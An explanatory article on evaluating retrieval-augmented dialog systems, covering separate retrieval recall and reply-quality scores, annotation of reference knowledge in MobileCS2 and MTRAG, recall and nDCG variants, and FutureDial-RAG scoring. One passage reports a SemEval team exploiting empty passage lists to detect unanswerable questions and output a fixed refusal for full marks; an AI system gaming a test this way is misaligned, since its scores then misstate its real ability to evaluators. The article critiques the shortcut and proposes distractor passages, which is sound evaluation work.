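# Scoring Retrieval Recall and Response Quality Separately in Retrieval-Augmented Dialog Systems

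## What a retrieval-augmented dialog system does and why it gets two scores

A retrieval-augmented dialog system is a conversational program that looks up information before it replies. Its retriever ranks the pieces in a knowledge base, such as passages, FAQ entries or product records, by their relevance to the conversation so far. Its generator, a language model, then writes the reply from the conversation and the top-ranked pieces. Evaluators often report a separate score for each part, one for what the retriever found and one for what the generator wrote.

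The system looks up information because a language model on its own is an unreliable source of facts. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe the best-known problem, hallucination, as text that is coherent and fluent but factually incorrect. They add that updating a model's stored knowledge requires costly retraining, and that general models often lack specialist knowledge. A knowledge base helps fairly directly with the last two problems, since an operator can edit a product record without changing the model. Whether it also prevents hallucination depends on how the generator uses the record.

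### One turn, step by step

Suppose a mobile-phone customer mentions a monthly card for Bilibili, a Chinese video site, and then asks, "What does my data plan include?" The customer's record shows that the plan costs 19.9 yuan a month and includes 15 GB of data for use on Bilibili in mainland China. The question is invented for illustration, but the record comes from the FutureDial-RAG challenge data, which Cai, Chen and colleagues built on real customer-service logs and describe in *The 2nd FutureDial Challenge* (2024).

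In their notation the user's messages are $u_1, u_2, \dots$ and the system's replies are $r_1, r_2, \dots$. At turn $t$ the system starts from the dialog context

$$c_t = (u_1, r_1, u_2, r_2, \dots, u_t),$$

with the texts joined end to end in that order. So $c_t$ is the whole conversation up to and including the latest question. The earlier turns matter here, because "my data plan" alone would fit any plan the company sells.

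The retriever gives each piece $z_i$ in the knowledge base a probability of being relevant. In the challenge's baseline, the example system that the organisers supplied, one encoder turns the piece into a vector, another turns the context into a vector, and

$$p_\eta(z_i \mid c_t) \propto \exp\left(\mathrm{Encoder}_p(z_i)^\top\, \mathrm{Encoder}_c(c_t)\right).$$

The better the two vectors match, the higher the piece ranks. The search covers the customer's records, the product list and the FAQ handbook. The top of the ranking becomes the retrieved knowledge $h_t$.

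The generator then writes the reply $r_t$ one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

$$p_\theta(r_t \mid c_t, h_t) = \prod_{j} p_\theta(y_j \mid y_{<j}, c_t, h_t).$$

Here $y_j$ is the token at position $j$ in the reply, $y_{<j}$ is everything written before it, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The whole pipeline fits on one line:

conversation $c_t$ → retriever → knowledge $h_t$ → generator (which also receives $c_t$) → reply $r_t$

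The formula only adds the retrieved knowledge to the generator's inputs. It does not require the reply to agree with $h_t$ or prevent the model from producing facts stored in its parameters during training.

### Four outcomes of the same question

Because the reply can depart from the retrieved knowledge, the customer's question can end in at least four ways.

| Retrieved piece | Reply | What happened |
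|---|---|---|
| The customer's plan | "You get 15 GB a month for Bilibili in mainland China, for 19.9 yuan." | Both parts worked |
| The customer's plan | "Your plan includes a monthly data allowance." | The generator left the right piece unused |
| A different plan, with 30 GB for any app | "You get 30 GB a month for any app." | The generator repeated the wrong piece faithfully |
| A different plan, with 30 GB for any app | "You get 15 GB a month for Bilibili in mainland China, for 19.9 yuan." | The generator answered correctly from memory, perhaps from advertising in its training text |

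A single score for good replies passes both 15 GB answers and fails the other two, so it groups together cases that need different fixes. Fixing the vague reply means changing the generator or its instructions, while fixing the 30 GB reply means improving the retriever. The correct reply from memory hides a retrieval failure, which will show as soon as the company changes the plan or a customer asks about a plan missing from the training text.

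Some arithmetic makes the ambiguity plain. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026), a paper on when a system should search at all, writes the chance of a correct answer through retrieval as $P_{ret} \cdot P_{gen}$: the chance that the retriever returns the right passages, times the chance that the generator answers correctly from them. The formula assumes that a model never answers correctly from wrong passages. To allow for answers from memory, one can add a term:

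$$P_{correct} = P_{ret}\,P_{gen} + (1 - P_{ret})\,P_{mem},$$

with $P_{mem}$ for the chance of a correct answer when retrieval has failed. A system that finds the right piece 90% of the time and uses it well half the time scores 45%, if memory adds nothing. So does one that finds it half the time and uses it well in 90% of those cases. A third system could retrieve correctly only 40% of the time, use 90% of what it finds, answer 15% of the rest from memory, and also score 45%.

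Real systems show the same mixture. In *RECTIFY*, Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald (2026) ran one generator with three retrievers on 100 synthetic questions and sorted the failures by the repair they needed. With a keyword retriever, 16 cases needed repair: seven had noisy passages, three lacked evidence for part of the question, and six had the evidence but the generator underused it. With a hybrid of keyword and semantic search, only six cases needed repair, five of them because the generator underused the evidence. All these failures can lower the same quality scores. The counts are small, and the same small model, Mistral-7B, wrote and judged the answers, so the proportions mean little. Sorting the failures is still useful, because a developer who saw only the average score would not know whether to change the retriever or the prompt.

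Studies differ widely on how much harm a wrong passage does. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly without retrieval and supplied three passages written to contradict the answer. GPT-4o lost the correct answer in 57% of cases and Llama 3.1 in 56%, though both are older models. With Wikipedia passages chosen to support the right answer, they still lost it in 38% and 42% of cases. The false content itself seems to account for about 15 to 19 percentage points of the losses, since the rest occurred even with passages meant to help. In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026), models searched repeatedly while working through scientific questions, and an average of only 6.7% of the answers that were correct from memory became wrong after retrieval. Nobody had planted falsehoods in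 that study, which probably explains part of the gap.

How often a system answers correctly from memory depends even more on the subject. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) reports that its system correctly answered 11.8% of the general-knowledge questions in Natural Questions for which no retrieved document contained the answer. Customer service leaves much less room for answering from memory. *Knowledge Augmented Finetuning Matters in both RAG and Agent Based Dialog Systems* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested systems on the FutureDial-RAG data without the knowledge base. Their Inform rate, the challenge's measure of how often a reply covers the information the user requested, was at most 0.011, against 0.145 for the paper's best system with a retriever. The two papers' measures are not directly comparable, but a model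 is very unlikely to have memorised a private customer record.

An overall score is still useful. In *RAGChecker*, Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024) distinguish users, who want one number for choosing between systems, from developers, who want to know the causes of errors. For developers, they split replies into claims and check each against the retrieved text and a correct answer. Context utilization is the share of the relevant retrieved information that appears in the reply, so it falls when the generator leaves the right piece unused. Noise sensitivity counts incorrect claims that the retrieved text supports, as in the 30 GB reply. Self-knowledge counts correct claims that no retrieved text supports, and Ru and colleagues consider a low value better when a system should rely only on its knowledge base. A phone company would surely want its system to do so when answering questions about a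 customer's bill.

### Terms for judging a reply

Coherence is how well a reply fits the conversation before it, and informativeness is how much of the information the user needs is in the reply. "Your plan includes a monthly data allowance" is coherent but contains almost none of that information. The 30 GB reply is just as coherent, and a reader who saw only the conversation would have no reason to lower its score.

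Faithfulness and factual accuracy are easy to confuse. A reply is faithful if the pieces that the generator received support its statements. It is factually accurate if its statements are true, whatever those pieces contain. The 30 GB reply is faithful but false, because it matches the retrieved record but misdescribes the customer's plan. The answer from memory is true but unfaithful, because the pieces that the generator received don't support it.

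The customer can also get a false answer when both components do their jobs. Suppose the company cut the allowance to 10 GB last week and nobody updated the record. The retriever returns the right record, and the generator copies the outdated "15 GB" from it. Lewis and colleagues deliberately created a similar situation. They listed 82 world leaders whose posts had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked their system who held each post. The same model named 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia but only 4% with a 2016 copy, presumably because it then mostly named the earlier office-holders.

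### History of split evaluation

Researchers were scoring the parts separately before the name "retrieval-augmented generation" existed. In *Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018; presented at ICLR 2019), pairs of people chatted about a topic. One of them, the "wizard", could read Wikipedia passages and marked the sentence behind each reply. Those marks allowed two tests. In the first, a model had to pick the sentence that the wizard had picked, and the best model did so 25.5% of the time on familiar topics. In the second, models wrote the reply, once with knowledge they had selected themselves and once with the wizard's sentence.

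The ranking of the models changed between those two conditions. When each design selected its own knowledge, the one with separately trained models for selecting and writing scored 18.9 on word overlap with the human reply, against 16.9 for the one that learned both jobs together. The joint design did better when given the wizard's sentence, at 35.5 against 30.6. The results with self-selected knowledge alone would suggest that the separate design was better overall, and would not show that the joint design made better use of good knowledge.

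In 2020, Lewis and colleagues instead trained the retriever's query encoder and the generator together, without labels for which document to fetch, and judged the system mainly by its final output. As a secondary check, they measured retrieval on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. In 71% of cases, the top document came from an article that annotators had marked as evidence, and in 90%, the top ten included a document from such an article.

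Dialog research soon returned to separate scores. *Beyond Domain APIs* (Kim, Eric and colleagues, 2020) took travel-booking conversations and added questions that no booking database could answer, such as whether a train allows dogs, and linked each question to FAQ entries. A track of the ninth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC9) used the task, and *Beyond Domain APIs* (Kim, Eric and colleagues, 2021) reported the results for 24 teams. Each system had to detect that a turn needed outside knowledge, select the knowledge and write the reply, with separate metrics for each step. The scores were not fully separate, because if a system failed to detect a turn that needed knowledge, that turn also counted as zero for selection and writing.

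Human raters then scored the replies of twelve finalists for "appropriateness" and "accuracy". For appropriateness, they saw only the conversation and the reply, so this score measures coherence. For accuracy, they compared the reply with the reference knowledge, the FAQ entry that annotators had marked as the right one. This differs from both faithfulness and factual accuracy as defined above, because the system may have retrieved a different entry and the marked entry may itself be wrong. How often a system ranked the right entry first correlated with the final human ranking at 0.86, compared with 0.65 for BLEU-1, which counts words shared with a human-written reply. Twelve systems are a small sample, but the result suggests that choosing the right entry mattered a lot to the raters.

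In 2024, FutureDial-RAG had separate tracks for retrieval and response generation. Cai and colleagues scored the first by recall, the share of the needed knowledge that appears near the top of the ranking, and the second by similarity to the human agent's reply together with the Inform rate. Their baseline ranked a correct piece of knowledge first in only 22.5% of cases and reached an Inform rate of 0.092. They wrote that the low Inform rate was presumably due to retrieval errors that carried over into the replies. Even with separate tracks, the second score depended on the retriever as well as the generator, because the generator worked from whatever the retriever had returned.

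### When the model decides what to search

In the one-line pipeline above, the retriever runs once, before the generator starts. Many systems now let the language model decide whether to search, where, and with what words, sometimes several times within a turn. The language model may then be the cause of a bad search, so the retriever and generator are less clearly separated than in that pipeline.

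Cai and colleagues built such a version for the customer-service data in 2025. Their model first chose whether to search the product list, the FAQ, the customer's records or nothing, and then wrote a reply. When it searched the FAQ, it put the right entry first 54.6% of the time, against 39.5% for the ordinary retriever. But it made the right decision in only 47.5% of the turns that needed the FAQ, and in 38.1% of those that needed the customer's records. On the challenge's combined score for replies, the two designs scored almost the same, at 0.594 and 0.590. It took a third score, for the decision itself, to show that the model searched better but was poor at deciding when to search. The models were small and old, and a current one would likely choose better.

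## Preparing the test dialogs and marking the knowledge each turn needs

People must decide what a retriever should find before they can score it. For each test turn, they prepare the conversation so far, $c_t$, and the reference knowledge, $G_t$, which is the set of pieces that annotators marked as needed. They also prepare a reference response, written or corrected by a human, and a knowledge base for the retriever to search.

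Test dialogs can come from existing logs or from new conversations. Cai and colleagues built MobileCS2, the dataset used in FutureDial-RAG, by annotating existing customer-service logs. For *MTRAG* (2025), Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues at IBM had annotators hold new conversations with a working system and correct its output as they went. Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues (2026) used the same method for *MTRAG-UN*, a set of deliberately harder questions.

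| | MobileCS2 | MTRAG | MTRAG-UN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogs | 2,751 real service logs | 110 conversations written for the test | 666 conversations written for the test |
| Turns | 22,606, of which 5,939 count as needing retrieval | 842, each a test turn | 666 test turns, one per conversation |
| One piece | An FAQ entry, product entry or customer record | A passage of up to 512 tokens | A passage |
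| Knowledge base | 4,108 shared pieces plus the customer's own records | Four collections with about 366,000 passages | The same four, plus two with about 86,000 passages |

### Which turns need knowledge

The MobileCS2 annotators labelled each turn with what the human agent was doing: consulting the FAQ handbook, searching the product list or the customer's records, looking up something else such as a branch address, setting up or cancelling a service, verifying the customer's identity, or none of these. Cai and colleagues count every turn with a label other than "none" as needing retrieval, which gives the 5,939 turns, or 26%. That is probably a little high, since sending a verification code is an action rather than a search. Anyone who reuses the data to score a retriever should check whether such turns have any marked knowledge.

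The "none" label means that a human agent could continue without looking anything up, but experienced agents know a lot by heart. In the log with the Bilibili card, the customer's next message is just "Correct." The agent then explains that the benefit will attach to the customer's phone number, which also works as a login on the site. The annotators marked no knowledge for this turn. A language model may well not know how the login works, but a test restricted to the 26% would not check what it tells the customer.

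Nearly every turn in MTRAG needs knowledge. Annotators marked at least one passage for 777 of the 842 turns, and only ten turns are remarks such as "Thank you". This uses annotators' time efficiently, but a system that searches at every turn loses almost nothing, so MTRAG is a weak test of whether a model can decide when to search.

Rosenthal and colleagues kept only one turn from each conversation and favoured difficult kinds of turn when choosing it. Only 8% of their test turns open a conversation, because earlier results had shown that opening questions are easier. Annotators had to write about eight turns for each one tested, but no two test turns share a conversation, so one odd conversation can't lower several results. Because the selection favours hard cases, a score on these turns isn't a reliable estimate of performance on ordinary traffic.

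Whichever turns an evaluator picks, stored dialogs also can't show how a system's mistakes affect the rest of the conversation. When a system answers the sixth turn, its context contains the reference replies to the first five instead of its own. Every system then faces the same conversation, which makes comparison fair and repeatable. But if a system misleads the customer at turn two, the reference reply replaces its answer before turn three, so the customer never reacts to the mistake.

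### What counts as one piece

A piece in MobileCS2 is a natural unit, such as a whole FAQ entry, so a retriever that finds the Bilibili record has found everything about that plan. If the company had stored the price and the allowance separately, the same question could need two pieces, and the retriever could miss either one.

Web pages and manuals have no such natural units, so Katsis and colleagues cut them into passages of 512 tokens, each overlapping the next by 100. The overlap preserves the context around sentences at the boundaries, but it also repeats roughly a quarter of the text in a long document. An annotator who marks one passage may not notice that the neighbouring passage contains the same sentence.

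The marks also depend on how the documents were split into passages. *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes an entry in a competition that used MTRAG. The organisers scored retrieval by passage ID, so the team kept the passages exactly as supplied. A team that wanted to test shorter passages would have had no marks to score them against. Evaluators who expect to split the documents differently later can have annotators mark the sentences that hold the answer, then count any passage containing those sentences as correct.

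### Working backward from the agent's reply

Six customer-service employees annotated MobileCS2 in about a week. They read each finished dialog and imagined themselves as the agent. When the agent seemed to have searched for something and the reply contained specific details, they inferred the search result from the reply and wrote it down. For example, if a customer said "Help me check my package", the annotator chose the label for searching customer records and copied down the package named in the agent's reply.

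The great advantage of these dialogs is that the customers are real. Many earlier datasets came from role-play, in which people received facts and acted out a dialog around them. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that these datasets contain few annotation mistakes, because the facts came first. But role-played dialogs lack the noise of real calls, and systems trained on them handle that noise poorly.

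The weakness is that the marks record what the agent used, which may differ from what the customer needed. If the agent forgot to mention a cheaper plan that covers the same data, the annotator has no reason to mark that plan, and a retriever that finds it gets no credit. If the agent quoted an expired price, that price becomes reference knowledge. Working backward from the reference response also ties the marked knowledge closely to it, which can inflate a generator's score in the reference-knowledge setting.

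To check quality, the employees worked in two teams, and each day one team checked 100 dialogs that the other had annotated. They agreed in 97% of cases. This suggests that careless errors were rare, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a checker who can see the existing label is more likely to accept it than to arrive at it independently. Cai and colleagues also don't specify whether they counted turns, labels or whole dialogs. If they counted turns, and only whether each needed knowledge, two people who guessed at random but marked the right overall share of turns would agree about 61% of the time. Agreement also can't reveal a mistake by the original agent, since both teams read the same reply.

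### Correcting a live system

Katsis and colleagues object to adding evidence to a conversation that already exists, because the answers and the evidence can end up oddly mismatched. In their own method, the knowledge is on the screen while the conversation happens. Thirteen trained annotators used a chat application connected to a retriever called Elser and to Mixtral 8x7B, by now an old language model. At each turn an annotator would:

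1. write a question;
2. read the passages that the retriever returned, discard the irrelevant ones and search for others that were missing;
3. correct the model's reply until it was faithful to the passages, appropriate, natural and complete;
4. label the question, including whether the passages could answer it.

The next question followed from the corrected reply. Each conversation took 30 to 60 minutes, so the 110 in the final set took about 55 to 110 hours before review. Reviewers rejected 16 of the original 126 conversations and made further repairs to 264 replies.

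The result gives a much more direct record of which passages support an answer, but the people asking weren't customers with a problem. They were told to vary the types of question and avoid staying on the same few passages, and that good conversations had questions that forced the annotator to edit the reply. Annotators edited 92% of replies, but this partly reflects that instruction and shouldn't count as a measure of how often such systems fail. The set also leans towards questions that Mixtral handled badly, which may not be the ones a newer model handles badly.

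Human correction didn't remove every error either. In *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues (2026) used several language models to compare reference responses with their passages. They report that a "notable fraction" of the responses were partly misleading or wrong, but give no percentage. One response confused how long IBM's cloud storage keeps data with how long IBM's Watson Assistant keeps it. An evaluator could run the same check before a test and send only the flagged responses to a person.

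### What the knowledge base contains

MobileCS2 does not include the phone company's actual databases, so Cai and colleagues rebuilt them from the annotations. They gathered every marked FAQ answer in the dataset into a handbook and every marked product into a product list, 4,108 pieces in all. The customer information marked in each dialog became a small database available only in that dialog. In an earlier dataset, they had built each dialog's whole knowledge base from that dialog alone, so sharing the handbook and product list across dialogs was more realistic.

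The customer databases are still very small. They hold 0.535 pieces on average, so at least 46% of dialogs have no customer record. A real account would contain old bills, past plans and messages, and much of the difficulty lies in choosing among them, which the retriever in this test rarely has to do.

Building the knowledge base from the answers guarantees that it contains the marked piece, so a miss is due to an error by the retriever or the annotator, never a gap in the handbook. But every shared piece is there because some agent used it, whereas a working handbook also contains expired promotions and rules that nobody has asked about lately, which can mislead a retriever. Duplicates are also a risk, because two annotators may record the same rule in different words. Unless somebody merges the entries, a retriever can return the unmarked one and be scored as wrong.

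For the English version, Cai and colleagues translated the knowledge first, pasted the translated names into the Chinese dialogs, and then had ChatGPT translate the rest. Otherwise, a product might have had one English name in the conversation and another in the product list.

MTRAG's four collections existed independently of the conversations. They cover Wikipedia, financial advice, government websites and technical documentation, and the smallest has about 50,000 passages. For MTRAG-UN, Rosenthal and colleagues added pages from banks and telecom companies. These are closer to the phone company's situation because several firms describe similar accounts or offers in similar words, and the retriever has to find the right firm's page. Searching collections this large is much more realistic, but an annotator can't read a whole collection.

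### Useful pieces that nobody marked

Suppose the Bilibili customer asks whether the 15 GB works in Hong Kong. The annotator marks the plan's record, which excludes Hong Kong, but not an FAQ entry that states the same exclusion. The retriever ranks the FAQ entry first and the record eighth. The generator can answer correctly from the top five pieces, but none of them is in $G_t$, so the measured recall for this turn is zero.

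Adding the FAQ entry to $G_t$ only partly solves the problem. If recall is the share of marked pieces found, a retriever that returns only one of the two pieces now scores one half, although either is enough to answer the customer. Annotators should therefore record whether the marked pieces are alternatives or are all needed for the answer.

Missing marks do more harm when they hurt some retrievers more than others. Katsis and colleagues consider it very likely that annotators missed some relevant passages, and they warn that their data may be biased towards Elser, the retriever used in collection. Annotators were shown Elser's top passages, but a useful passage that Elser ranked low was marked only if someone searched for it. Rosenthal and colleagues give the same warning about *MTRAG-UN*. Elser had the best recall in both papers, and it's hard to know how much of its lead comes from the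 way the data was collected.

In a hypothetical example, two retrievers each find a sufficient passage for 80 of 100 questions. The first retriever supplied the candidates that annotators marked, so all 80 of its successes count. For 15 questions, the second retriever found a sufficient passage that annotators had not marked, so it scores only 65 although it would serve users just as well. The usual precaution is to collect candidates from several different retrievers and have annotators judge them all without knowing which retriever returned each one.

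Ruan, Abudula and colleagues (2026), in *MTR-SUITE*, tried to measure how common such problems are. They audited six conversational retrieval benchmarks, though neither MobileCS2 nor MTRAG was among them. Writing $\hat{G}_t$ for all the documents that truly support an answer, they separate two errors:

- Annotation noise: $G_t \setminus \hat{G}_t$ is not empty, so at least one marked document is irrelevant.
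- Annotation sparsity: $\hat{G}_t \setminus G_t$ is not empty, so at least one useful document has no mark.

Finding every useful document in a large collection is impractical, so the researchers tested for sparse marking indirectly. They showed a language model the marked document and several similar ones from the search results, and asked which was most relevant. If the model repeatedly picks an unmarked document, the annotators probably missed a useful document. Seven models judged each benchmark, with a top score of 5.

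The three benchmarks with the largest collections, from about 200,000 to 50 million documents, averaged between 2.1 and 2.7 for completeness. The other three, which give the retriever at most a few hundred documents to search per question, averaged between 3.3 and 3.8. Six benchmarks are too few to be conclusive, but we would expect this pattern if annotators mark only what they happen to have read.

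Ruan and colleagues also had people check 300 cases in which a model had called an unmarked document relevant. In 98% of them, the document fully answered the question. This figure measures how often the model's flags were right, not how many questions lack a mark. Some of the unmarked documents were better than the marked ones. For a question about the types of irregular heartbeat, the annotator had marked a passage about causes, while an unmarked passage gave the number of types as twelve and described them.

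They also found noise. The first example in CORAL, a benchmark generated automatically from Wikipedia, paired a question about the geology of planets with a document about identifiers for digital publications. CORAL's makers revised the dataset after hearing of such cases. Ruan and colleagues write that noise makes models look better than they are, but this example suggests the opposite, because a good retriever would not return that document and would score lower as a result.

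The audit has a conflict of interest, since the same paper introduces a competing benchmark, which scored 4.7 for completeness. Language models wrote the new benchmark's dialogs, and Ruan and colleagues chose those models by comparing candidates on the audit's own scores, so the high score is not very informative. The evidence about the older benchmarks is stronger, because people confirmed the flagged documents. An evaluator can use the same method with little work by having someone read a sample of the top-ranked pieces that were counted as wrong.

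### Questions that the knowledge base cannot answer

Some customers will ask about things the company has never written down, and the system should then admit that it doesn't know. MobileCS2 is poorly suited to testing this because its reference knowledge comes from agents' replies. When an agent couldn't answer, the reply contained no knowledge to extract, so the turn presumably looks the same as one that needed no knowledge.

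MTRAG has about 55 unanswerable turns. For MTRAG-UN, Rosenthal and colleagues had annotators include at least two unanswerable turns in each conversation. In that set, a question counts as unanswerable if the annotator could find no relevant passage. Annotators often overlook useful documents, so a few of these questions probably have an answer in the collection, and a system that finds it will lose points for giving it.

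These turns can't contribute to recall, because they have no relevant passages and the share would be zero divided by zero. They do test whether the generator declines to answer, as it should. Other questions call for a clarifying question. In one test conversation, a user asked when "the season" of *Grey's Anatomy* premiered, but the passages described several seasons, so the reference response is to ask which one the user means. Rosenthal and colleagues label such questions underspecified and mark passages for several possible readings, so that evaluators don't confuse a missing answer with an unclear question.

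Poor preparation can easily spoil a test of whether systems abstain from unanswerable questions. This happened in a 2026 competition at SemEval, an annual series of shared language-processing tasks. One track gave every system the reference passages and scored only the reply. The organisers said on the competition's page, IBM's *MTRAGEval*, that they would not reveal during evaluation which questions were answerable. But unanswerable questions have no reference passages by definition. Bondarenko and colleagues noticed that all 97 of them came with an empty passage list, which revealed that they were unanswerable.

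Whenever the list of passages was empty, their system replaced the model's reply with "I don't have an answer." The scoring rules gave full marks for declining an unanswerable question, so this fixed sentence scored perfectly on nearly a quarter of the turns that counted towards the ranking. The rule helped because language models didn't reliably decline even when given no passages. Claude 4.5 Haiku declined 79% of these questions and Qwen2.5-32B only 24%.

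The team beat 25 others to win the track, scoring 0.783 overall, compared with 0.639 for the organisers' best baseline. Bondarenko and colleagues argue that the shortcut doesn't explain their success, since their combination of seven models also beat their best single model on answerable questions alone. But the scores on those questions were 0.785 and 0.782, a difference too small to be strong evidence.

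Their remedy is to supply distractor passages, which look related but don't contain the answer. Generators face such passages in practice too, because a deployed retriever nearly always returns something. Passages that an annotator rejected while looking for an answer are a good source of distractors, provided someone has read them closely enough to be sure they don't contain it. Answerable questions should get distractors too, so that every turn has the same number of passages. Otherwise a system could still use the number of passages to guess which questions to decline.

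## Scoring the retriever by recall

Recall@k measures how much of the reference knowledge is among the top $k$ retrieved pieces. Evaluators calculate it in two ways, which can give very different numbers. Write $R_{t,k}$ for the top $k$ pieces at turn $t$ and $G_t$, as before, for the reference knowledge. One version gives full credit for a single hit:

$$\text{hit}_t@k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } G_t \cap R_{t,k} \neq \varnothing \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

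The other is the fraction of the reference pieces that the retriever found:

$$\text{fraction}_t@k = \frac{|G_t \cap R_{t,k}|}{|G_t|}$$

In both cases the evaluator averages the result over all turns that have reference knowledge. Cai and colleagues use the hit version in FutureDial-RAG, checking "whether the ground-truth knowledge piece is in the top-k", while MTRAG uses the fraction.

The hit and fraction versions of recall give the same score when a turn has only one reference piece. They can differ when it has several. Suppose a customer asks how to activate and cancel a monthly card, and annotators have marked three FAQ entries as references. If the retriever puts only one of them in its top five, the hit version gives 1 and the fraction version gives 0.33.

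A score of 1 is fairer if the three entries are alternatives, and 0.33 is fairer if the reply needs all of them. Some cases are mixed. For example, if two entries explain activation and only the third explains cancellation, a retriever that finds one activation entry has met half of the customer's needs. If annotators have recorded which entries are alternatives, an evaluator can score the retriever by the share of needs for which it found at least one adequate entry, which is 0.5 here.

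It is often unclear which version of recall a published score uses. *GEMS-RAG* (2026), which describes a system for searching engineering standards, reports "Recall at 5" but gives full credit for retrieving one relevant chunk. Cai and colleagues write as if each turn had one correct piece, although some turns have several, and don't say how the score treats the others. Anyone comparing a new system with published numbers should run the same scoring script instead of writing one from the description.

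Recall also depends on the unit of text being scored. If the evaluator scores whole documents, a retriever that finds the right manual but returns the wrong page counts as successful. In *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026), recall over retrieved spans of text had a correlation of 0.35 with human evaluators' average scores, compared with 0.05 for document-level recall. A correlation of 0.35 is modest, but the difference is a good reason to measure recall over the pieces of text that the generator will read.

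### Why recall@1 can be 0.20 when nearly half the top results are right

Neither version of recall depends on the order of the pieces within the top $k$. Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, does. Kalervo Järvelin and Jaana Kekäläinen developed it in the early 2000s for search results that people read from the top down. Each relevant piece earns credit that shrinks with its rank, and the total is divided by the best total that any ranking could achieve:

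$$\text{nDCG}_t@k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{rel}_i / \log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{\min(k,\,|G_t|)} 1 / \log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $\text{rel}_i$ is 1 if the piece at rank $i$ is a reference piece and 0 if it isn't. In the example with three reference pieces, a perfect ranking scores $1 + 0.63 + 0.5 = 2.13$. If the one reference piece retrieved is at rank 1, the turn's nDCG@5 is $1/2.13 = 0.47$. If it is at rank 5, nDCG@5 falls to 0.18, although the fraction of reference pieces retrieved is still 0.33.

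Katsis and colleagues report both measures for MTRAG. Their best retriever, Elser, had these scores when it searched with rewritten questions:

| | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (fraction) | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| nDCG | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Elser's scores in the first column, a recall@1 of 0.20 and an nDCG@1 of 0.46, differ because only recall@1 depends on how many passages annotators marked relevant. nDCG@1 is 1 for a turn whenever the top passage is relevant, so Elser put a relevant passage first in 46% of turns. Recall@1 for such a turn is only $1/|G_t|$, and answerable turns in MTRAG have 2.8 relevant passages on average. Even a retriever whose first passage was always relevant would therefore fall well short of a recall@1 of 1. When Elser's first passage was relevant, it made up an average of 0.43 of the reference passages (0.20/0.46).

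This also affects comparisons between benchmarks. The FutureDial-RAG baseline has a recall@1 of 0.225 and Elser has 0.20 on MTRAG, but these figures use different versions of recall. At $k = 1$ the hit version equals nDCG@1, so 0.225 should be compared with Elser's nDCG@1 of 0.46. Even that comparison is weak evidence of which retriever is better, because the languages, knowledge bases and questions all differ.

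### The summed score in FutureDial-RAG

Cai and colleagues combine three values of recall into the score that ranked the retrieval track:

$$\text{score} = \text{recall@1} + \text{recall@5} + \text{recall@20}$$

A correct piece at rank 1 is also in the top 5 and the top 20, so it counts three times. At ranks 2 to 5 it counts twice, and at ranks 6 to 20 once. The maximum is therefore 3. On the development set, the baseline scored $0.225 + 0.387 + 0.573 = 1.185$. Taking differences between the three values shows where those points came from:

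| Rank of the first correct piece | Share of turns | Points per turn | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5% | 3 | 0.675 |
| 2 to 5 | 16.2% | 2 | 0.324 |
| 6 to 20 | 18.6% | 1 | 0.186 |
| Below 20 | 42.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 1.185 |

The sum is higher when a retriever ranks the right piece near the top, and it depends less on the choice of one cut-off. But it can give the same score to retrievers that would serve customers very differently. Suppose one retriever puts the right piece first in 40% of turns and misses the top 20 in all the others. A second never puts it first but ranks it between 2 and 5 in 60% of turns. Both score 1.2. If the generator reads only one piece, the first retriever helps in 40% of turns and the second in none. If the generator reads five, the first still helps in 40% of turns, but the second helps in 60%.

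The jumps between bands are also arbitrary. Moving a piece from rank 21 to rank 20 adds a full point for that turn, while moving it from rank 20 to rank 6 adds nothing. The organisers' three separate values are more useful to a developer than their sum.

### Choosing k

The best guide to $k$ is the number of pieces that the generator receives. For MTRAG, Katsis and colleagues chose five passages because five improved considerably on three and was still a manageable amount of text. Recall@5 is then the share of the reference knowledge that the generator had a chance to use. Recall@10 would also count passages that the generator never received.

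For FutureDial-RAG, it is less clear which recall figure matches what the generator uses. Cai and colleagues suggest that low recall@1 contributed to the baseline's low Inform rate, which would make most sense if the generator relied mainly on the top-ranked piece. In that case, the 0.186 points of recall added by ranks 6 to 20 would not have helped the customer.

Larger values of $k$ are useful when a system narrows its results in several stages. *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Lupart, Mekonnen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that came second of 38 in the retrieval track of the MTRAG competition. Its first stage selects 1,000 passages. A reranker, a slower model that compares passages with the question more carefully, cuts these to 20, and GPT-4.1 uses the whole conversation to pick the best ten. The generator receives five. Since no later stage can recover a passage that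 an earlier one dropped, recall@1000 measures the first stage, recall@20 the second, and recall@5 what reached the generator.

Lupart and colleagues measured the effect of each stage with nDCG:

| | nDCG@1 | nDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval with rewritten questions | 0.491 | 0.484 |
| After the reranker | 0.512 | 0.548 |
| After GPT-4.1 | 0.533 | 0.548 |

The last stage put a relevant passage first more often but didn't improve the top five as a whole. It may not have improved the replies much, since the generator read all five passages. How much their order matters depends on the model. An evaluator who doesn't know how a generator responds to order should report recall@5 alongside nDCG@5.

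Recall never falls as $k$ grows, so an evaluator who looked only at recall would always send the generator more text. But the extra pieces can distract the generator and make its reply worse.

### What the retriever gets as its query

A retriever's recall can vary considerably with the query it receives. The simplest query is the customer's latest message, but a message like "Does it work in Hong Kong?" doesn't name the plan. The whole conversation includes the name, but also everything else the customer has discussed. With query rewriting, a language model turns the message into something like "Does the data in the Bilibili monthly card work in Hong Kong?" and the retriever searches with the rewritten version.

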